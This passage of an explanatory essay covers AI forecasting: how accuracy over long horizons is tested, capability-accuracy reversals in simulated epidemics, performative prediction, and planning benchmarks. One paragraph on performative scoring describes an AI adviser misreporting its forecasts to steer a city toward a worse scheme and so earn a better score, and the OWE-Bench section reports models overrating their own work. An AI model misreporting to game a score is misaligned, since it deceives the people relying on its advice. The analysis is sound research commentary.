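Randomised experiments avoid this problem because they measure effects on real people. A lottery decides who receives the intervention, so the people who receive it and those who don't differ only by chance beforehand. An AI system could predict the difference in outcomes between the two groups before anyone knows the results, and researchers could score its predictions with a measure like capture.

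A useful test of how well a forecaster predicts effects would combine many experiments, because the results of a single one are usually too imprecise. Suppose a city gives free bus passes to 1,000 commuters by lottery and compares them with 1,000 who didn't win. Afterwards, 34% of the winners and 30% of the others travel by bus. The estimated effect is four percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about zero to eight, so the experiment can't distinguish well between a forecaster who predicted one point and another who predicted seven.

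The choice of experiments matters as much as their number. Published results may already be in the system's training data, so it should make its predictions before the results are published. The test should also include experiments that found no effect or a harmful one. If 80% of the experiments in a collection worked as intended, a system could get 80% of the directions right by always predicting success. Scoring predictions of the size of the effects as well would make this strategy less effective.

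Even accurate predictions of experiments would leave some of the city's questions unanswered. An experiment with 1,000 free passes measures the effect of giving passes to a few people. If the city gave them to everyone, the buses might become so crowded that some passengers went back to their cars.

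## Whether accuracy holds over years and for extreme outcomes

A city planning a ten-year transport programme needs forecasts ten years ahead and some idea of how badly things could go. The main public records of AI forecasts provide very little evidence of accuracy over that long a period or for extreme outcomes, because almost all the forecasts scored so far covered less than a year.

### The horizons tested so far

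The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, according to Hindustan Times. The bot tournaments in FutureEval last about as long, so most of their questions resolve within weeks or months.

In the design that Karger and colleagues published, each ForecastBench dataset question requires forecasts for 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and for three, five and ten years ahead. The first round took place in July 2024, so its one-year forecasts came due in July 2025. Its three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, its five-year forecasts in 2029 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034.

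The newest systems have even shorter records. When FRI announced parity in July 2026, Cassi's latest system had been on ForecastBench since May, so it could have had dataset scores only for its 7-day and 30-day forecasts. The superforecasters' record already included forecasts for a year ahead. Adjusting for difficulty can't show how a system would do at a horizon where it has no scores.

Some market questions stay open for years, and the first ones to resolve are a misleading sample. For example, a set of 100 questions might cover events that each have a 20% chance of happening before 2035. If four of the events happen by 2026, those four questions resolve Yes, but none can resolve No until 2035. A forecaster who correctly said 20% every time would have a Brier score of 0.64 on the resolved questions, which is worse than the 0.16 of a forecaster who said 60%. ForecastBench's published design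 reduces this bias by scoring open questions against the current market price, but this makes the score depend on the market again.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

### Why long-range records stay thin

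The best way to study long-range forecasting would be a series of experiments with many forecasts and several methods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that researchers would have to wait at least ten years for each experiment's results.

AI models don't stay in use long enough for their ten-year forecasts to be checked. The first ForecastBench round tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their ten-year forecasts resolve in 2034. By then, hardly anyone will still be deciding whether to trust GPT-4o, and people will have to guess how well its results apply to its successors.

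Asking more questions doesn't help much, because all the ten-year questions from one round cover the same decade. A major war or a pandemic could spoil hundreds of forecasts at once. If the scores on 1,000 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, they are only as informative as about ten independent questions. With that correlation, ten is the limit (one divided by the correlation) no matter how many questions are added, so getting past it requires forecasts that cover more decades.

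### People who forecast up to 25 years ahead

Human forecasters have longer records, though even superforecasters earned their reputation on fairly short-term questions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) studied forecasters in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. According to Hindustan Times, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

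AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the figure for regular forecasters as 100 days, not 60, perhaps because it uses a different measure of accuracy. By either figure, the superforecasters had a large advantage for most of a year. But *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the tournament's horizons ranged from a few weeks to several months, so its results can't show whether the advantage lasts for decades.

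*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on longer periods. It scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores over the three horizons, next to the base uncertainty, which is the score for always forecasting the overall share of events that happened.

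| Forecasters and topic | Brier score | Base uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| Other forecasters on nuclear weapons | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| Specialists on borders | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Other forecasters on borders | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The nuclear specialists' error was less than half the base uncertainty, which is impressive because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the overall share. Expertise on borders made no significant difference. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up to the study, concludes that decision-makers should prefer the specialists' nuclear forecasts whatever probability they require before acting. It finds no clear advantage for the border specialists.

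The forecasters' errors grew with the horizon, by about 0.002 Brier points a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. This doesn't necessarily mean that their skill declined, because a longer period leaves more time for things to change. On the nuclear questions, 1 of 42 events happened within 5 years and 5 of 42 within 25 years. Base uncertainty, which is the error of someone who knows only the overall share, therefore rose by about 0.08. The forecasters' error rose by only about 0.04, so their lead over that baseline grew.

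The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of questions. Those five events involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, and India was on only the first. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give people a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Their results show that some useful 25-year forecasts are possible, but a city's traffic in 25 years may be much harder to predict than the number of nuclear powers.

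The study also suggests a check that researchers could apply to AI systems without waiting. If the risk of an event in each period is f and stays constant, the risk that it happens at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A constant 10% risk every five years adds up to 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures and were also the most accurate. Unless there is a reason for the risk to change, a system whose answers for 5, 10 and 25 years don't fit together has at least one of them wrong, though answers that do fit together can also all be wrong.

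### Disasters that haven't happened

In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened between 2007 and 2022, the same forecasts would have put the specialists behind, with 0.40 against 0.37.

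The problem remains even with many independent questions. Suppose 100 disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% every time, and another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score despite underestimating every risk tenfold.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it heavily penalizes giving tiny probabilities to events that happen. If exactly one of the 100 disasters occurs, the correct forecaster leads by only 0.008 on the total Brier score but by 1.4 on the total logarithmic score. If no disaster occurs, the forecaster who underestimated the risks still scores better under both rules.

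The people who developed human forecasting tournaments don't claim that the tournaments can measure extreme risks. In a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolved quickly. A bot's success on quickly resolved questions is therefore weak support for its estimate of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

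### Longer horizons in a simulated game

Researchers can run a computer game far into its future in minutes and generate as many extreme outcomes as they need. In ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark built on the strategy game Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked models about dates from 30 to 210 turns ahead. For quantities such as a civilisation's gold, they measured error as CRPS divided by a fixed range, for example 2,000 for gold. The average error of nine models rose 4.8-fold, from 0.134 at the nearest horizon to 0.639 at the furthest.

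Even an excellent forecaster would show some of this increase, because the amount of gold a civilisation might have varies much more after 210 turns than after 30. The yes/no scores are easier to interpret. The average Brier score rose from 0.205 to a peak of 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at the furthest horizon. A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at the furthest horizon.

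The models also greatly underestimated the chance of severe losses. Each model produced a 10th percentile, the value that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. At the two furthest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended below it.

Nobody can convert turns into years, so these results don't show how many years ahead AI forecasts of the real world stop working. The models also had no search tools.

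### Growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that better models increased these errors in certain long-range forecasts. All three work at FRI and also created ForecastBench-Sim.

One study ranked 28 models by general capability, using an index that combines many benchmark results, and compared this ranking with how accurately the models forecast quantities in the game. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns but −0.42 at 210 turns, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. On the game's yes/no questions, more capable models still tended to forecast better, with a correlation of +0.45.

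Merrill and colleagues think the more capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth but then gave it too much weight. When a treasury's growth has been accelerating, such a model raises its 90th percentile, the value it gives the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. In the game, 91% of treasuries later fell by more than 40% from their peak, which left the high estimates far above the outcome. The more capable models gave wider ranges, so false precision wasn't the cause.

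The pattern was clearest for gold. Correlations were also negative for territory, population and number of cities, which can all fall sharply, but none of these three correlations was statistically significant by itself. Correlations were slightly positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score.

To test the explanation, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. They gave models 60 days of unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse (correlation −0.62). In a control with steady growth and a similar drop, more capable models did better (correlation +0.61). An appendix describes this control as showing no correlation, but more capable models didn't do worse in either version. A drop alone therefore doesn't cause the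 problem. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never stops, where the more capable models might well have done best.

One study directly tested how changing a model affects its forecasts. It compared a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the longest forecast horizon, this training made the smaller model's error at least ten times as large in 41% of simulated epidemics, and the larger model's in 63%. It never increased error that much in the steady-growth control.

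Even with the most extreme results excluded, the larger assistant model's average error was about 36 quadrillion cases a day, in simulated populations of at most a million people. The model wasn't given the population size. A harness that had this figure could reject such forecasts automatically, but a forecast only five times too high would be harder to catch.

### An error that yes/no scores miss

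The two kinds of score can conflict, as in this invented example. Two forecasters predict the number of measles cases in a state, and the benchmark question is whether there will be more than 500. The actual count is 600.

| Forecast | Chance of more than 500 | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on 400 cases, 80% on 700 | 80% | 0.04 | 72 |
| 10% on 400 cases, 90% on 5,000 | 90% | 0.01 | 3,566 |

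The second forecaster gets the better Brier score because it was more confident that cases would exceed 500. Its CRPS is about 50 times worse because it expected 5,000 cases. A health department deciding only whether to open an extra ward at 500 cases can use either forecast. A department ordering supplies for each patient would waste a lot of money if it relied on the second.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar disagreement in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, before vaccination. They used every season with enough data, 1,339 counting each state separately, so they didn't select seasons in which growth had stopped unexpectedly. They gave the models 12 weeks of case data. The correlation between capability and accuracy under CRPS was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead but −0.42 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead.

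Adding a few more yes/no questions might not have revealed the problem. At 16 weeks, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds, so the penalty must come mainly from thresholds higher than almost any case count that occurred.

This suggests that a few enormous overestimates caused the reversal. Most of the forecasts were too low. On average, only 21% of outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have, although Merrill and colleagues describe the problem as overestimating routine seasons. More capable models came closer to the correct 90%, but three models had average errors above 100,000 cases. A more capable model might therefore be a better choice for forecasting a typical season, but not for someone who needs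 to avoid even one extreme error.

The result also depends on measuring error in number of cases rather than as a ratio. If a state has 1,000 cases, a forecast of 10,000 is wrong by 9,000 and a forecast of 100 is wrong by 900, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. CRPS therefore penalizes the overestimate much more. In an epidemic, the underestimate could easily do more harm, because hospitals wouldn't prepare. Merrill and colleagues are right to recommend scores that cover the whole range of outcomes, but users should also check that the score penalizes the errors that would harm them most.

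### Whether newer models and more context would help

The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and the pattern might not continue in stronger models that have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most models in the epidemic and historical tests also ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

More reasoning probably wouldn't have been enough, though. When three of the strongest models used more reasoning on some of the measles data, the long-range correlations hardly changed. In the game, where models used their normal settings, the correlation among the 11 that reasoned before answering was −0.56, but that is too few models to establish much.

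Unlabelled numbers are an unusually hard test, because a real forecaster would know what the numbers measured, so the researchers also gave the models descriptions of some of the data. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation for COVID-19 cases from −0.49 to +0.39. But most of these models had training data that included the pandemic, so the improvement may reflect recall of what happened instead of reasoning about how epidemics end. For measles, a sentence describing the numbers only as communicable disease data moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. This is better evidence that context helps, because the sentence didn't identify the disease, state or year.

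Context didn't improve the hyperinflation forecasts. Four models correctly described the crises in their answers to 46 of 48 direct questions, but more capable models still gave worse forecasts than less capable ones. Claude Opus 4.6's text for one Brazil forecast included the line "hyperinflation could also stabilize", but the forecast still followed the trend. The model's middle estimates were about seven million times too high. The researchers chose only 12 hyperinflation episodes, all because growth stopped, so these episodes can't show how often a model would make this mistake in practice.

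There was no reversal in influenza seasons, where growth was less explosive. Long-range forecasts therefore call for the most caution when the quantity grows at an accelerating rate, and for less when it changes slowly and steadily.

### The repeated underestimation of AI progress

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate growth, as they have repeatedly with AI progress. Astral Codex Ten cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize.

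One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. Several misses are more worrying, unless they amount to a single error, as some experts argue.

Forecasts for a single year can look badly calibrated even if every probability was right, because the outcomes may be correlated. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 AI milestones a 5% chance of happening that year, and five happen. If the milestones were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.3%, and the forecasters would look badly calibrated. But suppose there was a 10% chance of a year of fast progress, in which each milestone had a 50% chance, and that in any other year none could happen. Each milestone would still have a 5% chance overall, but the chance of five or more would be about 10%.

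After a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress, forecasters should expect faster progress in the next, and keep adjusting until they are as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. Underestimates several years in a row therefore suggest that they adjusted too little. This inference is weaker if the forecasts were all made at the same time, because forecasts made in 2022 about each of the next four years could all share one mistake. People who compile lists of failed forecasts may also overlook milestones that arrived late, which would make underestimates seem more common than they were.

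Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasts might be better if they started from a big idea rather than historical frequencies. Its example is scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. But following a big idea about growth is close to what the models did in the simulated epidemics. An instruction to trust growth would have improved many forecasts of AI progress but made the epidemic forecasts worse. A forecaster needs a good reason to think that growth will continue or stop, such as the number of people left to infect or the supply of computer chips.

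Errors about AI can also cause errors in other long-range forecasts. Forecasts of employment and electricity demand in 2036 both depend on assumptions about AI, so one mistaken assumption could make a system's otherwise sound forecasts of both wrong.

### Models trained only on old text

Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal test of long-range forecasting as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it what happens next. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, so researchers would have to train a new one only on text from before a chosen date. They could then ask it about the 25 years after that date and score the answers immediately.

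If such a model's training text ended in 1997, researchers could compare its answers with those of Tetlock's 34 forecasters on the same questions about nuclear weapons and borders. They could also train separate models on text up to 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975, and test each on the following 25 years. Four test periods that don't overlap would be better than one, though still few.

Keeping later information out would be difficult. A scanned book from 1920 may include an introduction from 1990, and Zhang and Stadie found that even one document containing the outcome can improve a forecast. Developers also usually use examples written by modern people or AI systems to train models to follow instructions, and those examples could reveal what happened later.

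The questions can leak answers too. Asking a model trained on text up to 1925 about atomic bombs hints that they turned out to matter. Using questions that people wrote at the time, or asking the same question about every country, would be safer.

Less text survives from earlier periods, so models trained on it would probably be much weaker than current ones. If one of them forecast poorly 25 years ahead, the cause might be the long horizon or the weak model. Researchers could investigate this by training models of several sizes and testing each at one year and at 25. If the larger models were better at one year but not at 25, a current system's success in short tournaments would be poor evidence about its long-range forecasts. If they were better at both, that would be some reason to expect current systems to do better still, assuming the coming decades are about as predictable as past ones.

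Choosing the training cutoff date involves a compromise. A model trained on everything published before 2014 could learn from much of the web and would be more like the systems people use now, but researchers could test it on only about twelve years, all from the same period of history.

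## What planning requires beyond accurate forecasts

A city with accurate traffic forecasts for the next ten years would still need a transport plan. Someone would have to think of possible schemes, decide what they should achieve and build them in a sensible order. De Neufville suggests in Telling the Future that the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them.

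### From forecasts to a choice

In decision theory, the simplest kind of planning is choosing the action with the highest expected value. With a for an action, y for a possible outcome and U(y) for how much the planner values that outcome, the expected value is

EV(a) = Σ P(y|do(a)) × U(y)

with the sum taken over all the outcomes. The probabilities have to be causal forecasts, because confounding can make ordinary conditional forecasts misleading.

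The best choice between plans depends on how much their outcomes are worth to the planner, which no forecasting score measures. Suppose a road charge costs $4 million and has a 70% chance of ending a city's traffic jams, while a bus lane costs $1 million and has a 90% chance of an improvement half as valuable. If ending the jams is worth $10 million to the city, the charge has an expected value of $3 million (0.7 × 10 − 4) and the bus lane $3.5 million (0.9 × 5 − 1). If ending the jams is worth $20 million, the values are $10 million and $8 million, so the charge becomes the better choice even though the forecasts are the same.

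The better forecaster can make the worse choice even when the goal is settled. In this invented example, a city is choosing between two schemes that cost the same and are equally valuable if they succeed, so it wants the one more likely to succeed. The excess Brier score, the avoidable part of the error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance of success.

| | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 | Excess Brier score on each | Choice |
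|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 60% | 50% | 0 | Scheme 1 |
| System A | 54% | 56% | 0.0036 | Scheme 2 |
| System B | 90% | 80% | 0.09 | Scheme 1 |

System A's excess error is one twenty-fifth of System B's, but it picks the wrong scheme because it slightly overestimates one and slightly underestimates the other. System B's forecasts are 30 points too high for both schemes, so its errors cancel when the city compares them.

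System B would give bad advice on whether to build anything at all. If each scheme cost 70% of the value of success, neither would be worth building. System A would correctly reject both, while System B would recommend building scheme 1 at an expected loss.

Accuracy also limits how bad a choice can be. If a planner picks the worse of two schemes, the chance of success it gives up is at most the sum of its two forecasting errors. That limit is 12 percentage points for System A and 60 for System B. The example shows only that a better forecaster can make a worse choice, which may not be the usual result.

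In real tests, too, better forecasts and better decisions don't always go together. *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI decisions, found that letting models reason for longer could help them pick the right option more often but make their Brier scores worse. The models became overconfident, including when they were wrong. In finance, Xu and colleagues cite a gap between forecasting skill and investment performance in the M6 forecasting competition.

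The cost of an error can also depend on its direction. *LLM Agent Based Renewable Energy Forecasting Using Edge and IoT Data* (2026), a review of wind and solar forecasting, notes that the forecast with the smallest average error may not be the cheapest for a power grid to use. Overestimating supply can cost the grid operator a very different sum from underestimating it by the same amount.

### What a question-setter supplies

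A forecasting question arrives with most of the planning already done. The table compares a typical tournament question with a ten-year transport programme.

| | What the tournament supplies | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Options | No actions to choose between | Think of charges, bus lanes and railway lines |
| Outcomes | One question with exact criteria | Realise that drivers may fill the side streets |
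| Goal | A scoring rule | Weigh cleaner air against shopkeepers' income |
| Order of steps | None needed | Get the extra buses running before the charge starts |
| Moment to revise | A deadline | Notice that a scheme is failing and change it |
| Execution | A form for submitting a number | Hire staff, install cameras and stay within budget |

The Freeciv advice experiment by Li and colleagues also shows how much the list of options can matter. Each game had six plans: the player's original plan, its own revision and four revisions based on advice. The researchers chose the plan that did best in two trial runs, then measured its score in two others. Choosing from all six plans instead of the player's own two raised the final score by 2.36 points, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 4.19.

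When the researchers instead chose plans using an adviser's forecasts alone, none of the four advisers produced a clear gain. The advisers had helped create good plans, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify those plans from the advisers' forecasts.

Two of the games resemble the example of Systems A and B. In the first, where Claude Opus 5's advice saved two cities, Opus 5 had forecast that the player's original plan would end with a score of about 155, and very probably between 132 and 174. Four runs of that plan ended between 83 and 111. The forecast was poor, but the revised plan still finished 22 points higher on average than the original.

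In the second game, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only a 7% chance that the player would lose any cities, and the player lost none. Its forecast of the score was also fairly good, with three of the four runs ending inside its range. But it still recommended higher taxes and more defences. The player followed this advice, did less research as a result, and finished eight points lower. Li and colleagues picked these games afterwards as illustrations, so they can't show how often good forecasts are accompanied by bad advice.

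### Forecasts of the planner's own actions

The outcome of a plan depends partly on what the planner does later, so the planner has to forecast its own behaviour. A tournament forecaster can nearly always ignore this problem.

Suppose a road charge has an even chance of working. It would gain the city $100 million if it works and lose $80 million if it fails and stays in place. Introducing it permanently has an expected value of $10 million. The city could instead spend $15 million on a one-year trial and cancel the charge if it fails, for an expected value of 0.5 × $100 million − $15 million = $35 million.

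The trial is worth that much only if the city would cancel a failed charge. If its politicians would keep a failed charge half the time, to avoid admitting a mistake, the value falls to $15 million. If they would always keep it, the trial loses $5 million on average, and the city would do better to introduce the charge permanently. The city can't learn which of these cases it is in from a forecast of whether the charge will work, even a perfect one.

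The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions in a plan. Ten yearly decisions between two options, each followed by one of two outcomes, produce 4¹⁰ histories, or just over a million. A planner can in principle work backwards from the last decision, but real decisions have far more than two options, so in practice it has to judge which histories to consider.

Current models tend to overestimate the quality of their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the instructions and the log of a run it had already finished, then forecast the run's score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon, even though the prompt described how the hidden cases differed from those used in development. The prompt also included a question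 about the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious. When the hidden cases differed from the development cases by design, the forecasts reflected only 27% of the resulting drop in score.

These forecasts should have been easier than a planner's because the work was already finished. This optimism may do little harm when an agent compares two plans it would carry out itself, since it overrates both. It matters more when the agent decides whether to do a job or delegate it. An agent that overrates its own chances by 30 percentage points would put a 50% chance of completing a job at 80%, and would keep the job even if a contractor had a 70% chance.

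### Forecasts that change the outcome

People and markets, unlike the weather, react to forecasts about them. Researchers call this performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. In one of its examples, a family learns that a model uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a student will do, so it buys more books.

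The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. All three argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction and find a forecast that comes true after people respond to it.

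A simple model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows how this could work in an election. If a candidate looks certain to win, some supporters stay at home and the race becomes closer. With p for the chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and f for the published forecast, the new chance is

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

Suppose p is 90%. Publishing 90% lowers the chance of winning to 64% (w = 0.64), so the forecast is 26 percentage points too high. Publishing about 78% lowers the chance to about 78%, so that forecast is right.

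Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. A prediction of high inflation can lead workers to ask for higher wages and shops to raise their prices. In the paper's model, the chance of high inflation moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it moves 80% of the way and was originally 60%, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 92% and has a better expected score of 0.08. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome, and here it rewards the forecaster for making high inflation more likely.

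A forecast can be accurate and still be harmful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions, even when those predictions influence events, but warns that they aren't always desirable. A useful warning may also score badly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If a system predicts an 80% chance that a patient will develop a serious infection and doctors prevent it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64.

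Sometimes no single forecast can be right because the forecast itself affects the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. In this example, there are always many cases without distancing and never many with it. Any forecast above 50% is wrong because it triggers the order, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because it doesn't. The solution is to forecast the outcome of each action separately. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it stays correct whatever the government does.

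This solution creates another problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action gets a score. Suppose scheme X has a 60% chance of success and scheme Y has 5%. If an adviser reports this honestly, the city chooses X and the adviser can expect a Brier score of 0.24. If the adviser reports 0% for X and 5% for Y, the city chooses Y and the adviser can expect 0.0475. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser gets a better score by steering the city to the worse scheme. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that predictors can steer decisions by misreporting, and proposes making them compete in a zero-sum contest. It also describes ways an AI system might learn to influence outcomes without anyone intending it, such as by searching through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

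These results are mostly theoretical. Xu and colleagues note that published forecasts can influence markets but that existing tests of AI forecasters haven't demonstrated the effect. A planner still can't ignore this effect, because people will react to the decisions it announces.

### Judging what leaders will do

A planner also has to predict what other people will do for reasons of their own. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, a 2026 FutureSearch paper by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, examined how well AI agents do this. It used 1,417 questions from October 2025, mostly about politics, policy and economics, and a frozen archive of about 15 million documents. The best single agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a Brier score of 0.131. FutureSearch also built a more elaborate reference system, which scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the agent on the same questions.

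Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the others were those where it trailed the reference system most. Including the second group reduced hindsight bias, because the reference system had done better without knowing the outcome. The experts still judged most of the forecasts high quality, but found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24 of them.

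Some errors were specific to forecasting. For instance, the agent would explain why an extreme outcome was unlikely and then also lower the probability of a milder one. The errors that matter more for planning were those in which the agent misjudged what political and business leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said.

One question was whether a union of Nigerian university staff would declare a new national strike of at least a week by the end of 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike, which had started too early to count. Its president said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back", but he also said the union would meet before deciding. The agent found the second remark during its research, left it out of its final analysis, and gave a 72% chance of a new strike. The reference system gave 30%, citing progress in negotiations and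 the fact that the union usually gave the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union and the government signed an agreement in December without another strike.

In the second case, a recycling and waste bill had appeared repeatedly on the agenda of Brazil's lower house without coming to a vote. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, but none about COP30, the climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The government wanted an environmental success to show its guests, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. The reference system had given 70%. In a second run, the agent learned about the summit but still gave only 35%.

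The first run on the Brazilian bill failed because the agent didn't look for the right information, and the second because it gave too little weight to what it found. Liptay and colleagues tested the skills of finding and weighing information separately by giving the models research summaries and no search tools. The score of Opus 4.6 worsened from 0.131 with its own research to 0.153 with the summaries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way (0.143 and 0.141). Opus 4.6 therefore led because of its research. A planner needs both skills, and an ordinary forecasting score can't show which one a system lacks.

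The reference system also emphasised how its forecast might be wrong much more often than the three leading single agents did. This was among the three most prominent themes in 38% of its explanations, compared with 4–10% of theirs. The comparison is imperfect because another AI model judged which themes were prominent and the reference system's explanations had a different format. A planner would also benefit from emphasising how its forecasts might be wrong.

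The 24 errors don't give an error rate, because the researchers selected forecasts that had gone badly. They reviewed only one agent, whose model Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. Many of the questions were about politics, which may have made errors about leaders look more common than they would be elsewhere. FutureSearch also sells forecasts, so it benefits from showing that a standard agent has weaknesses its own system avoids. Still, the agent was only observing these leaders, and a planner's task is harder because the leaders may also be trying to work out what the planner will do.

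### Measuring plans directly

The obvious way to test planning is to give a system a goal and let it act, and several benchmarks do this with simulated businesses. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run online shops, traces the idea to Vending-Bench (2025), in which an agent operates one vending machine over roughly two thousand messages. According to *YC-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, every model tested on Vending-Bench fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered. A sequel, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who work against the agent.

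*CEO-Bench* (2026) argues that running a vending machine may not require much foresight, because an agent that restocks it sensibly earns money almost immediately. It instead puts the agent in charge of a simulated company, where large investments pay back only much later. The agent can't see everything about the company, and the market keeps changing. The harness affected performance, as it did in the forecasting tournaments. Agents running inside the coding programs Claude Code and Codex took fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

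Other benchmarks add AI competitors. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The agents negotiated and traded with one another, each trying to earn as much as possible. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the most money, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to deal with others that reacted to its decisions, which almost never happens in a forecasting tournament.

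Most of these tests judge an agent mainly by how much money it accumulates, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes. Like a forecaster's trading account, this total doesn't show what caused a poor result. A shop might lose money because the agent expected too many customers, forgot to reorder, or never thought of lowering its prices. *Business Arena* (2026) therefore also examines which opportunities were available and whether the agent took them. It can't simply compare the agent's decisions with a list of correct ones, because a realistic market has no single right strategy.

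Strategy games have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that a player's results reflect a mix of its knowledge of the game, its planning and its ability to carry out a plan. Their advice experiment separates these factors better than most experiments do, because the same AI player carried out every plan.

A system's success rate can fall steeply on longer tasks even if it plans well. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested two models from 2025 on increasingly long tasks in a simulated physical environment. Success fell from 93% to 7% for a version of GPT-5 and from 96% to 4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But even with a perfect plan, a system that completes each step 95% of the time will finish only 60% of ten-step tasks and 21% of thirty-step tasks.

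*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a way to separate these effects. Researchers test the system on each stage from a prepared starting point, combine the results to predict its success rate on the whole task, and compare this with its actual success rate. If the predicted rate for a ten-step task is 60% and the system succeeds 60% of the time, its step-by-step reliability explains the whole drop. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, something else, such as forgetting an earlier decision, must explain the other 20 points.

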